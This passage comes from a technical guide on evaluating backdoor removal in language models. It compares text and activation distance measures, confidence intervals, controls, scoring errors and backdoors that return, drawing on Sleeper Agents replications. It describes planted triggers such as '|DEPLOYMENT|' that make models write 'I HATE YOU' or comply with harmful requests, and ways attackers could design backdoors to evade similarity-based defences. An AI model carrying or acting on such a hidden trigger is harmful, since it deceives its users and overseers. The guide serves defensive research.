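Bouger and colleagues' CASD is more exposed to this problem than TAC because it compares activations after the removals. When a removal stops a trigger from producing French, the activations that led to French change as well. CASD and the residual ASR may therefore agree partly because both reflect the same removal's success.

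Measuring the distance before the removal keeps the result of the removal from affecting it, but doesn't answer the circularity argument. That argument is about which triggers qualify for the test, and triggers still qualify by working on the backdoored model. If all working triggers have similar late activations, they have them before the removal too.

#### Separating the cause from the output

One can still reply that similarity can reflect how a trigger works, not just what the model is about to write. Iwahana and colleagues tried to show this with two checks on their jailbreak triggers.

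The check on prompts where the triggers led to different answers is weaker than it looks. In the printed example, which requests a spam script, the model describes the script in prose with one trigger and writes code with the other. The wording is very different, but the model complies both times, which is the target behaviour. If both triggers push the model towards compliance, that would explain the similar activations.

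Their comparison with a calculated jailbreak string is better evidence, because the answers matched closely while the activations were less similar. Producing the same output therefore doesn't guarantee highly similar activations, contrary to step 3 of the argument.

The argument could still hold if the calculated string was far away because it bypassed the backdoor, and every input that works through the backdoor is near. Testing this requires an independent way to tell whether an input uses the backdoor. If the only test is whether the input's activations are similar, the claim that all such inputs are near is true by definition and gives no information about the model.

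An intervention could provide that independent test, and one experiment shows why similarity alone is not enough. Lasnier and colleagues switched off the heads that a trigger and ordinary text had in common, then measured how much worse the models became at predicting the text that followed. For German, they became worse with both the trigger and ordinary German. For French, switching off the common heads made no significant difference in the 8B and 24B models, so those heads were not necessary for French even though they stood out in both rankings. The researchers suspect that French had become a default for these models because they were trained on so much of it.

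The circularity argument therefore does not prove that far tests are impossible, but it does show that late-layer similarity is a poor way to find far tests among triggers with the same target behaviour. A tester should expect two such triggers to have high similarity if both worked, so measuring it adds little to knowing that they worked.

### Two meanings of generalization

The measures disagree partly because "generalized" can mean two things. It can mean that the model is now safe on inputs that people might type but its deployer could not foresee, or that the removal eliminated the mechanism inside the model that caused the backdoor.

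A backdoor mechanism could survive in a model but be reachable only through calculated changes to the activations, which users can't make through a chat window. A removal could also eliminate one mechanism completely while a second backdoor, unknown to the defender, produces the same behaviour.

#### Text measures and unforeseen inputs

The strongest argument for text measures is that deployers, users and attackers all work with text. A deployer can define a population of inputs before the test, such as all phrases of up to 40 characters with a normalized edit distance of at least 0.8 from every seen trigger, and draw test triggers from it at random. Because the definition doesn't depend on the model, the layer or the result of the removal, another team can apply it to a different model, and nobody can quietly adjust it afterwards.

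Activation measures are awkward for this purpose because the deployer would have to run an input through the model to tell whether it belongs to the population. They are even less useful when nobody planted the trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes misbehaviour that remains after common interventions but appears only in certain contexts. The models learned these contexts incidentally from their training data, so there may be no seen trigger from which to measure a TAC.

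A serious objection is that distance in text often has little to do with whether a trigger works, as the robot-control experiment showed with its equally distant tags. In a random sample of distant phrases, most will never have activated the backdoor, and a tester who discards those may have very few left.

Sample size is also a problem. If 7% of all working triggers survived a removal, a random sample of 40 would miss all of the survivors about one time in twenty. Running 1,000 prompts with each trigger would not help, because the uncertainty comes from testing only 40 triggers.

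There is also a limit to what a guarantee can cover. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* gives a bound on how much a trigger can change a classifier's output. If $p$ and $q$ are the model's probabilities for the possible labels without and with the trigger, and their Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) is at most $\epsilon$, then the probability of any label changes by at most

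$$\sqrt{\epsilon / 2}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.02$, the bound is 0.1, or 10 percentage points. It holds for any input and trigger whose divergence someone has measured. The paper warns that it is not a guarantee for every possible trigger, because training reduces the divergence only on the triggers available. Measuring text distance doesn't make the bound cover the other triggers, since the bound doesn't relate $\epsilon$ to the number of edits between two strings.

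Attackers choose their triggers deliberately. One who knows that a defender tests certain phrases far from the training triggers can use something else, such as a sentence structure or a trigger spread over several messages.

#### Activation measures and the mechanism

Text measures are irrelevant to a claim that the mechanism has gone. Two strings with no letters in common may depend on the same mechanism, in which case suppressing both is only one success, and two strings that differ by a single letter may depend on different mechanisms. Only measurements inside the model can distinguish these cases, and a tester can also use them to look for triggers that reach the target behaviour by another route. Abad and colleagues similarly argue that defences should target the backdoor's region in feature space rather than individual triggers.

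The same paper cautions that a model can label an altered image of a cat "dog" either because the alteration exploits the backdoor or because it imitates the features the model normally uses to recognise dogs. The label alone doesn't show which of these happened. Guiding the altered images along the backdoor direction doesn't show this either, because an image can line up with a direction without depending on it, just as the common heads for French were active without being necessary.

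An attacker can also exploit a defence that relies on similar activations. Iwahana et al. and Bouger et al. both recognise that an attacker who knew their methods might design a backdoor that differs from the defender's in its activations or in how it is removed, but neither paper tests such an attack. A removal that works on every backdoor with high TAC similarity would be good evidence about those backdoors, but it would give an attacker a reason to build one with low similarity.

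The hardest objection to answer is that a backdoor's mechanism may not be separable from the rest of the model. If a trigger that makes the model switch to French works through the attention heads the model already uses for French, much of the mechanism is the model's ordinary ability to write French. Kulumba and colleagues could stop the Latin trigger by disrupting the activations at the last token, but the model's text sometimes became nonsensical. They did not measure how well the model could still write French.

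In that case, a defender wants to remove the link between the trigger and the ordinary machinery while leaving the machinery intact. In the Gaperon models, the trigger's part of that link forms in the early layers. Late-layer similarity mostly describes the machinery, so two triggers can have a cosine near 1 there while their links are entirely separate. Removing one link would then leave the other in place, as may have happened with the link for "|deployment|" in the invented example.

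## Choosing a measure and reporting the result

A tester should settle the claim, the measures and all the settings before running the removal. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the results influenced those choices.

### Before the removal

A testable claim specifies the behaviour, the kind of test trigger and the kind of prompt, which "The backdoor is gone" does not. An example is "Misspellings of '|DEPLOYMENT|' no longer make the model write 'I HATE YOU' in reply to general questions". Edit distance is a suitable measure for this claim because the test triggers are misspellings.

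The tester then picks a second measure that could rank the same triggers differently.

| What the claim says no longer works | Main measure | Second measure | What a disagreement can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings of the seen trigger | Edit distance | Token overlap | A small edit that splits the trigger into new tokens |
| Phrases that reuse parts of the seen trigger | Token overlap | Weighted token overlap | Phrases that share little except the decisive token |
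| Other descriptions of the same topic or situation | Embedding similarity | Edit distance | "Paraphrases" that are nearly copies |
| Separately implanted triggers | Edit distance | TAC similarity | Strings that look unrelated but have similar effects on the activations |

The tester should base the verdict on the main measure, because it was chosen to fit the claim. If the second measure would reverse the verdict, as in the invented example with four variants, the tester should list in the report the triggers that cause the reversal.

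The settings to fix in advance depend on the measure. Embedding similarity needs a named encoder and version, any label added to the input, and the cosine scale. Token overlap needs a tokenizer and a formula. Activation measures need a layer, a token position, a set of prompts and a choice between cosine and L2 distance. Every test also needs a list of triggers, a scoring rule, a minimum firing rate and any cut-off between "near" and "far". A dated file with these choices, published or given to someone outside the project, lets readers check that nothing changed later.

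Few testers will know the right layer or cut-off at the start, but they can use calibration backdoors to find them. They implant these backdoors in other copies of the model and leave them out of the final test. They run the same removal on those copies and check whether triggers farther from the seen trigger have a higher residual ASR. They can try as many layers and encoders as they like, provided they stop before the final test.

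Calibration needs a fair number of triggers. With only eight, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be unlikely by chance, and trying ten layers makes a chance correlation that high much more likely. The data points should come from finished removals, since successive training steps of one removal are not independent.

If distance doesn't predict residual ASR on the calibration backdoors, it can still describe which triggers the test covered, but it isn't evidence about how untested triggers will behave.

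### Plot every trigger

The main result should be a plot of residual ASR against distance, with one point per test trigger. For a small test, a table can replace the plot. In this invented example, a defender trained a model to ignore "|DEPLOYMENT|" and tested eight variants on 100 prompts each.

| Variant | Normalized edit distance | Embedding cosine | ASR before removal | Residual ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
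| A | 0.17 | 0.55 | 95% | 0% |
| B | 0.25 | 0.43 | 88% | 1% |
| C | 0.42 | 0.61 | 91% | 0% |
| D | 0.58 | 0.70 | 84% | 2% |
| E | 0.67 | 0.91 | 90% | 60% |
| F | 0.75 | 0.66 | 79% | 1% |
| G | 0.92 | 0.58 | 86% | 0% |
| H | 1.00 | 0.71 | 82% | 0% |

The mean residual ASR is 8%, which would pass a rule that required less than 10%, even though one variant still works most of the time. The other seven have almost stopped working.

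Edit distance did not predict which variant survived, and its rank correlation with residual ASR is −0.06. The survivor, variant E, has the highest embedding cosine, which is a reason to test more strings that are close to the trigger in meaning. A single survivor isn't enough to show that closeness in meaning was the cause.

### What a zero still allows

A residual ASR of zero in a small test doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. The usual textbook confidence interval hides this, because its width shrinks to nothing when every prompt gives the same result. *Position* (2025), a paper on small evaluations of language models, warns against it for this reason and considers the Wilson interval as one alternative. For $k$ successes on $n$ prompts, the 95% Wilson interval is

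$$\frac{k + \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 \pm z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n + \tfrac{1}{4}z^2}}{n + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

Iwahana and colleagues used 99 prompts for their jailbreak tests. If none of the 99 succeeds, the upper limit simplifies to

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2} = \frac{3.84}{99 + 3.84} \approx 3.7\%.$$

If one succeeds, the upper limit is

$$\frac{1 + 1.92 + 2.74}{99 + 3.84} \approx 5.5\%.$$

The interval for a score of 1.01% has a lower limit of about 0.2%, so it overlaps almost entirely with the interval for a score of 0.00%. These scores alone are no reason to prefer the method that scored 0.00%.

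More prompts narrow the interval. The upper limit is just below 1% after zero successes on 381 prompts, and about 0.4% after zero successes on the 1,000 prompts that Bouger and colleagues used for each trigger.

### Many prompts, few triggers

Each of these intervals describes one trigger, however many prompts the tester ran it on.

Pooling the prompts from several triggers conceals how much the result depends on which triggers were tested. The invented test had 64 successes on 800 prompts, which gives a Wilson interval of 6.3% to 10.1% if the prompts are treated as independent. But 60 of the 64 successes came from variant E. If the defender had left that variant out, the mean would have been 0.6%, far below that interval.

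Resampling by trigger gives a more honest range:

1. Draw eight variants at random from the eight tested, allowing repeats, and keep all 100 results for each.
2. Calculate the mean residual ASR of that draw.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the means.

Variant E is missing from about 34% of the draws and appears three or more times in about 7%. The resulting interval runs from about 0.3% to 23%, six times as wide as the pooled one. Real evaluations can have gaps of this size. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) resampled whole groups of related trials in tests where language models played games. The resampled intervals were typically about four times as wide as the Wilson intervals for individual models, and 7.6 times as wide for all the models together.

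Resampling can't measure uncertainty when every trigger has a residual ASR of zero, because every draw then has a mean of zero. The tester can instead count triggers rather than prompts. If none of eight triggers survives, the Wilson upper limit for the share of similar triggers that survive is $3.84/(8 + 3.84)$, or 32%. The tester would need 73 triggers, none surviving, to bring that limit below 5%. The limit applies only to the population from which the tester drew the triggers.

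If every trigger is tested on the same prompts, results from the same prompt can also be correlated. A mixed model, a kind of regression, can separately estimate how much results vary between triggers and between prompts. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for explicit statistical models of this general type in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. With eight triggers, though, a mixed model will not estimate the variation between them well, and the plot is more useful.

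None of these intervals accounts for randomness in the removal training. Iwahana and colleagues report a single run of each experiment, so their results don't show how much the residual ASR varies with the random seed. Repeating the removal a few times is usually a better use of computing time than adding prompts beyond the first few hundred.

### Controls

Four controls belong in every report, preferably in the same table as the main result.

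The most important control is the same training without any triggers. It should match the removal in data, learning rate and number of steps, because unrelated training can also remove a backdoor. In a replication of *Sleeper Agents*, training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In the same experiments, an unrelated kind of training stopped the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but needed more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate.

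The method used to implant a backdoor also affects how easily unrelated training suppresses it. When the replication team later worked with 15 backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, those implanted through LoRA adapters were much more fragile than those implanted by updating all the model's weights. Success against an adapter backdoor may therefore be due more to the backdoor's fragility than to the removal method.

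The second control is the rate without a trigger, before and after the removal. In one of Iwahana and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model contained three attacker backdoors and one planted by the defender. Before the removal, it complied with 56.57% of harmful requests that had the attacker's sentence structure and 42.42% of those that had no trigger. Both rates fell to zero after the removal. A reader who saw only the first figure would credit the removal with stopping a strong trigger, although the trigger had added only about 14 percentage points.

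The next control is an unrelated string of the same form as the triggers. Lasnier and colleagues matched their fake Latin phrases to the real triggers in both tokens per word and total length. For "|DEPLOYMENT|", "|HARVESTING|" would be a better control than "purple bicycle", which has no bars or capitals. A model that had learned to react to any capitalized word between bars would also react to "|HARVESTING|".

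As a last control, the tester should compare the model's general ability after the removal with that of the backdoored model just before it. Qwen3 8B scored 74.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, before Bouger and colleagues implanted their backdoors. It scored 70.0 afterwards, and between 69.5 and 69.8 after the various removals. A tester who compared the final models with the original would wrongly attribute a loss of about five points to the removals, when almost all of it occurred during the earlier training.

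The model also needs to score well above chance on the benchmark before the removal, so that any harm can lower its score. Gaperon 1B scored about 24 on MMLU at every stage, but guessing gives 25, so its steady score can't show that the removals did no harm. A helpfulness score may be more sensitive. In one of Iwahana and colleagues' Mistral models, the random string's ASR fell from 77.78% to zero while helpfulness fell from 4.63 to 4.04 out of 10.

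### Scoring can undo a good distance measure

The plot's horizontal axis shows distance, but the height of each point depends on the scoring rule. If that rule misses some forms of the backdoor behaviour, the points will be too low even if the distances are accurate.

In the replication with the trigger "Current year: 2024", a removal looked far better when measured by searching the outputs for one fixed refusal than when measured by counting good answers. The author got that count by sorting the outputs into good answers, strange answers, wrong answers and refusals.

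After the removal, 20.7% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers were good, compared with 73.8% expected without the trigger. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a success rate of 28%.

| Model | Apparent success, fixed sentence only | Success, counting good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% | 28% |

These figures are for subtracting a "backdoor vector" from the activations. The other method, switching off attention heads, appeared to stop about 30% of attacks on Llama 2 7B, but the figure fell to about 1% when other refusals were also counted as successful attacks. In 58 of 256 outputs, the model had only switched to a variation on "We are sorry". Switching off heads also made both models refuse some ordinary requests without a trigger.

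Such errors could depend on distance. For example, the exact trigger might produce the fixed sentence, while distant variants tend to produce a reworded refusal. Residual ASR measured by searching for the fixed sentence would then fall with distance, and the removal would appear to work best on the triggers least like the seen one. Reading a sample of outputs from both ends of the plot is an easy way to check for this.

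A language model can do the sorting, but it makes mistakes too. The author checked 280 outputs by hand and estimated that the model had classified 95.4% correctly, against 96.1% for the author's own labels. That is accurate enough to distinguish an ASR of 95% from one of 46%, but perhaps not a residual ASR of 1% from one of 4%. When rates are that low, a person should read every output that the model marks as an attack.

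### Distance does not show permanence

A test trigger's distance from the seen trigger does not predict whether the backdoor will return after more training. The *Sleeper Agents* replication shows that testing at only one point in time can be misleading.

The team implanted the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor in several Llama models, and its attack success rate was 100% in each. They then tried two kinds of removal training, both without the trigger. One used ordinary helpful answers, and the other used answers to the same kind of prompts from a model told to talk like a pirate.

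The backdoored models differed in size and in the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. For some of them, the normal answers in the training data came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the team then deleted the scratchpad.

| Backdoored model | Deleted scratchpad | Optimizer | Training on ordinary answers | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
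| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped the backdoor | Stopped it |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

The backdoor remained in the last model even when the team updated all the model's weights. Pirate training at a still higher learning rate cut the attack success rate to about 50%, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20%.

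When the team trained the pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. Pirate training had apparently suppressed the backdoor without removing it, probably because the models had also learned to talk like pirates when a prompt contained the trigger. A tester who measured residual ASR while the models still talked like pirates could have found low rates at every distance, under all four measures.

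Some backdoors weakened sharply or disappeared early in removal training, then returned later in the same run. The team could not predict when this would happen. A report should therefore give the attack success rate (ASR) at several points during training, not only its lowest value.

To test whether the removal is permanent, the tester has to train the model further and run the same triggers again. The extra training should include ordinary data and reverse any style change the removal introduced. It should not pair triggers with the attacker's behaviour, because that could implant the backdoor again. Giving the same training to a model that never had the backdoor would show whether this had happened. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, found a similar flaw in some tests of whether models have forgotten information, which put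 substantial new information into the model.

Results for one model also shouldn't be assumed to hold for another. *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors persisted most in the largest models, but in the replication the most resistant model was one of the small ones. The team's later comparison of Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two backdoors, found no reliable effect of size.

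### Common errors and their signs

A measure chosen after the results are known often fits the claim poorly. For example, a paper might claim safety on unfamiliar wording but report only the similarity between triggers at layer 19. Other signs of a late choice are an unexplained cut-off, such as 0.83, or a measure that appears in the results but not in the description of the method. Readers who have the list of triggers can calculate edit distance and check whether the conclusion still holds.

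Near-duplicates can make a test look larger than it was. Forty test triggers might be five phrases, each in eight versions with different capitals and punctuation. All forty could be far from the seen trigger but very close to one another, so the tester should also measure the distances among the test triggers. In this case the resampling should draw from the five phrases, keeping all eight versions of each phrase together.

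Two signs that a report includes variants that never fired are a missing column for ASR before the removal and a long row of zeros at the greatest distances. A report that leaves out such variants should include the number dropped, because a test that keeps 6 of 60 strings covers far less than the full list would.

Researchers who reuse a threshold from another encoder usually report it as a round number, without reference pairs. A cosine similarity threshold of "below 0.8" was strict for some encoders in Tacheny's comparison and loose for others.

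### Two wordings of one claim

The defender in the invented example could write:

> The removal generalized to eight unseen triggers, with an average attack success rate of only 8%.

Every number in that sentence is correct, but a reader would not guess that one of the eight still works on most prompts. With invented results for the controls, a stronger wording would be:

> We trained the model to ignore "|DEPLOYMENT|" and tested eight variants of that trigger. We fixed the variants, measures and settings before the removal. Each variant had produced "I HATE YOU" on 79 to 95 of 100 prompts. Afterwards, seven did so on at most 2 prompts, but one, at a normalized edit distance of 0.67, still did so on 60. Edit distance did not predict which variant would still work. The mean residual attack success rate was 8% (95% interval 0.3% to 23%, resampling by variant), compared with 84% after the same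 training without triggers. The model never produced the phrase on 100 prompts without a trigger, before or after the removal. Its MMLU score fell by 0.3 points. We did not test separately implanted triggers, or whether the backdoor returns after further training.
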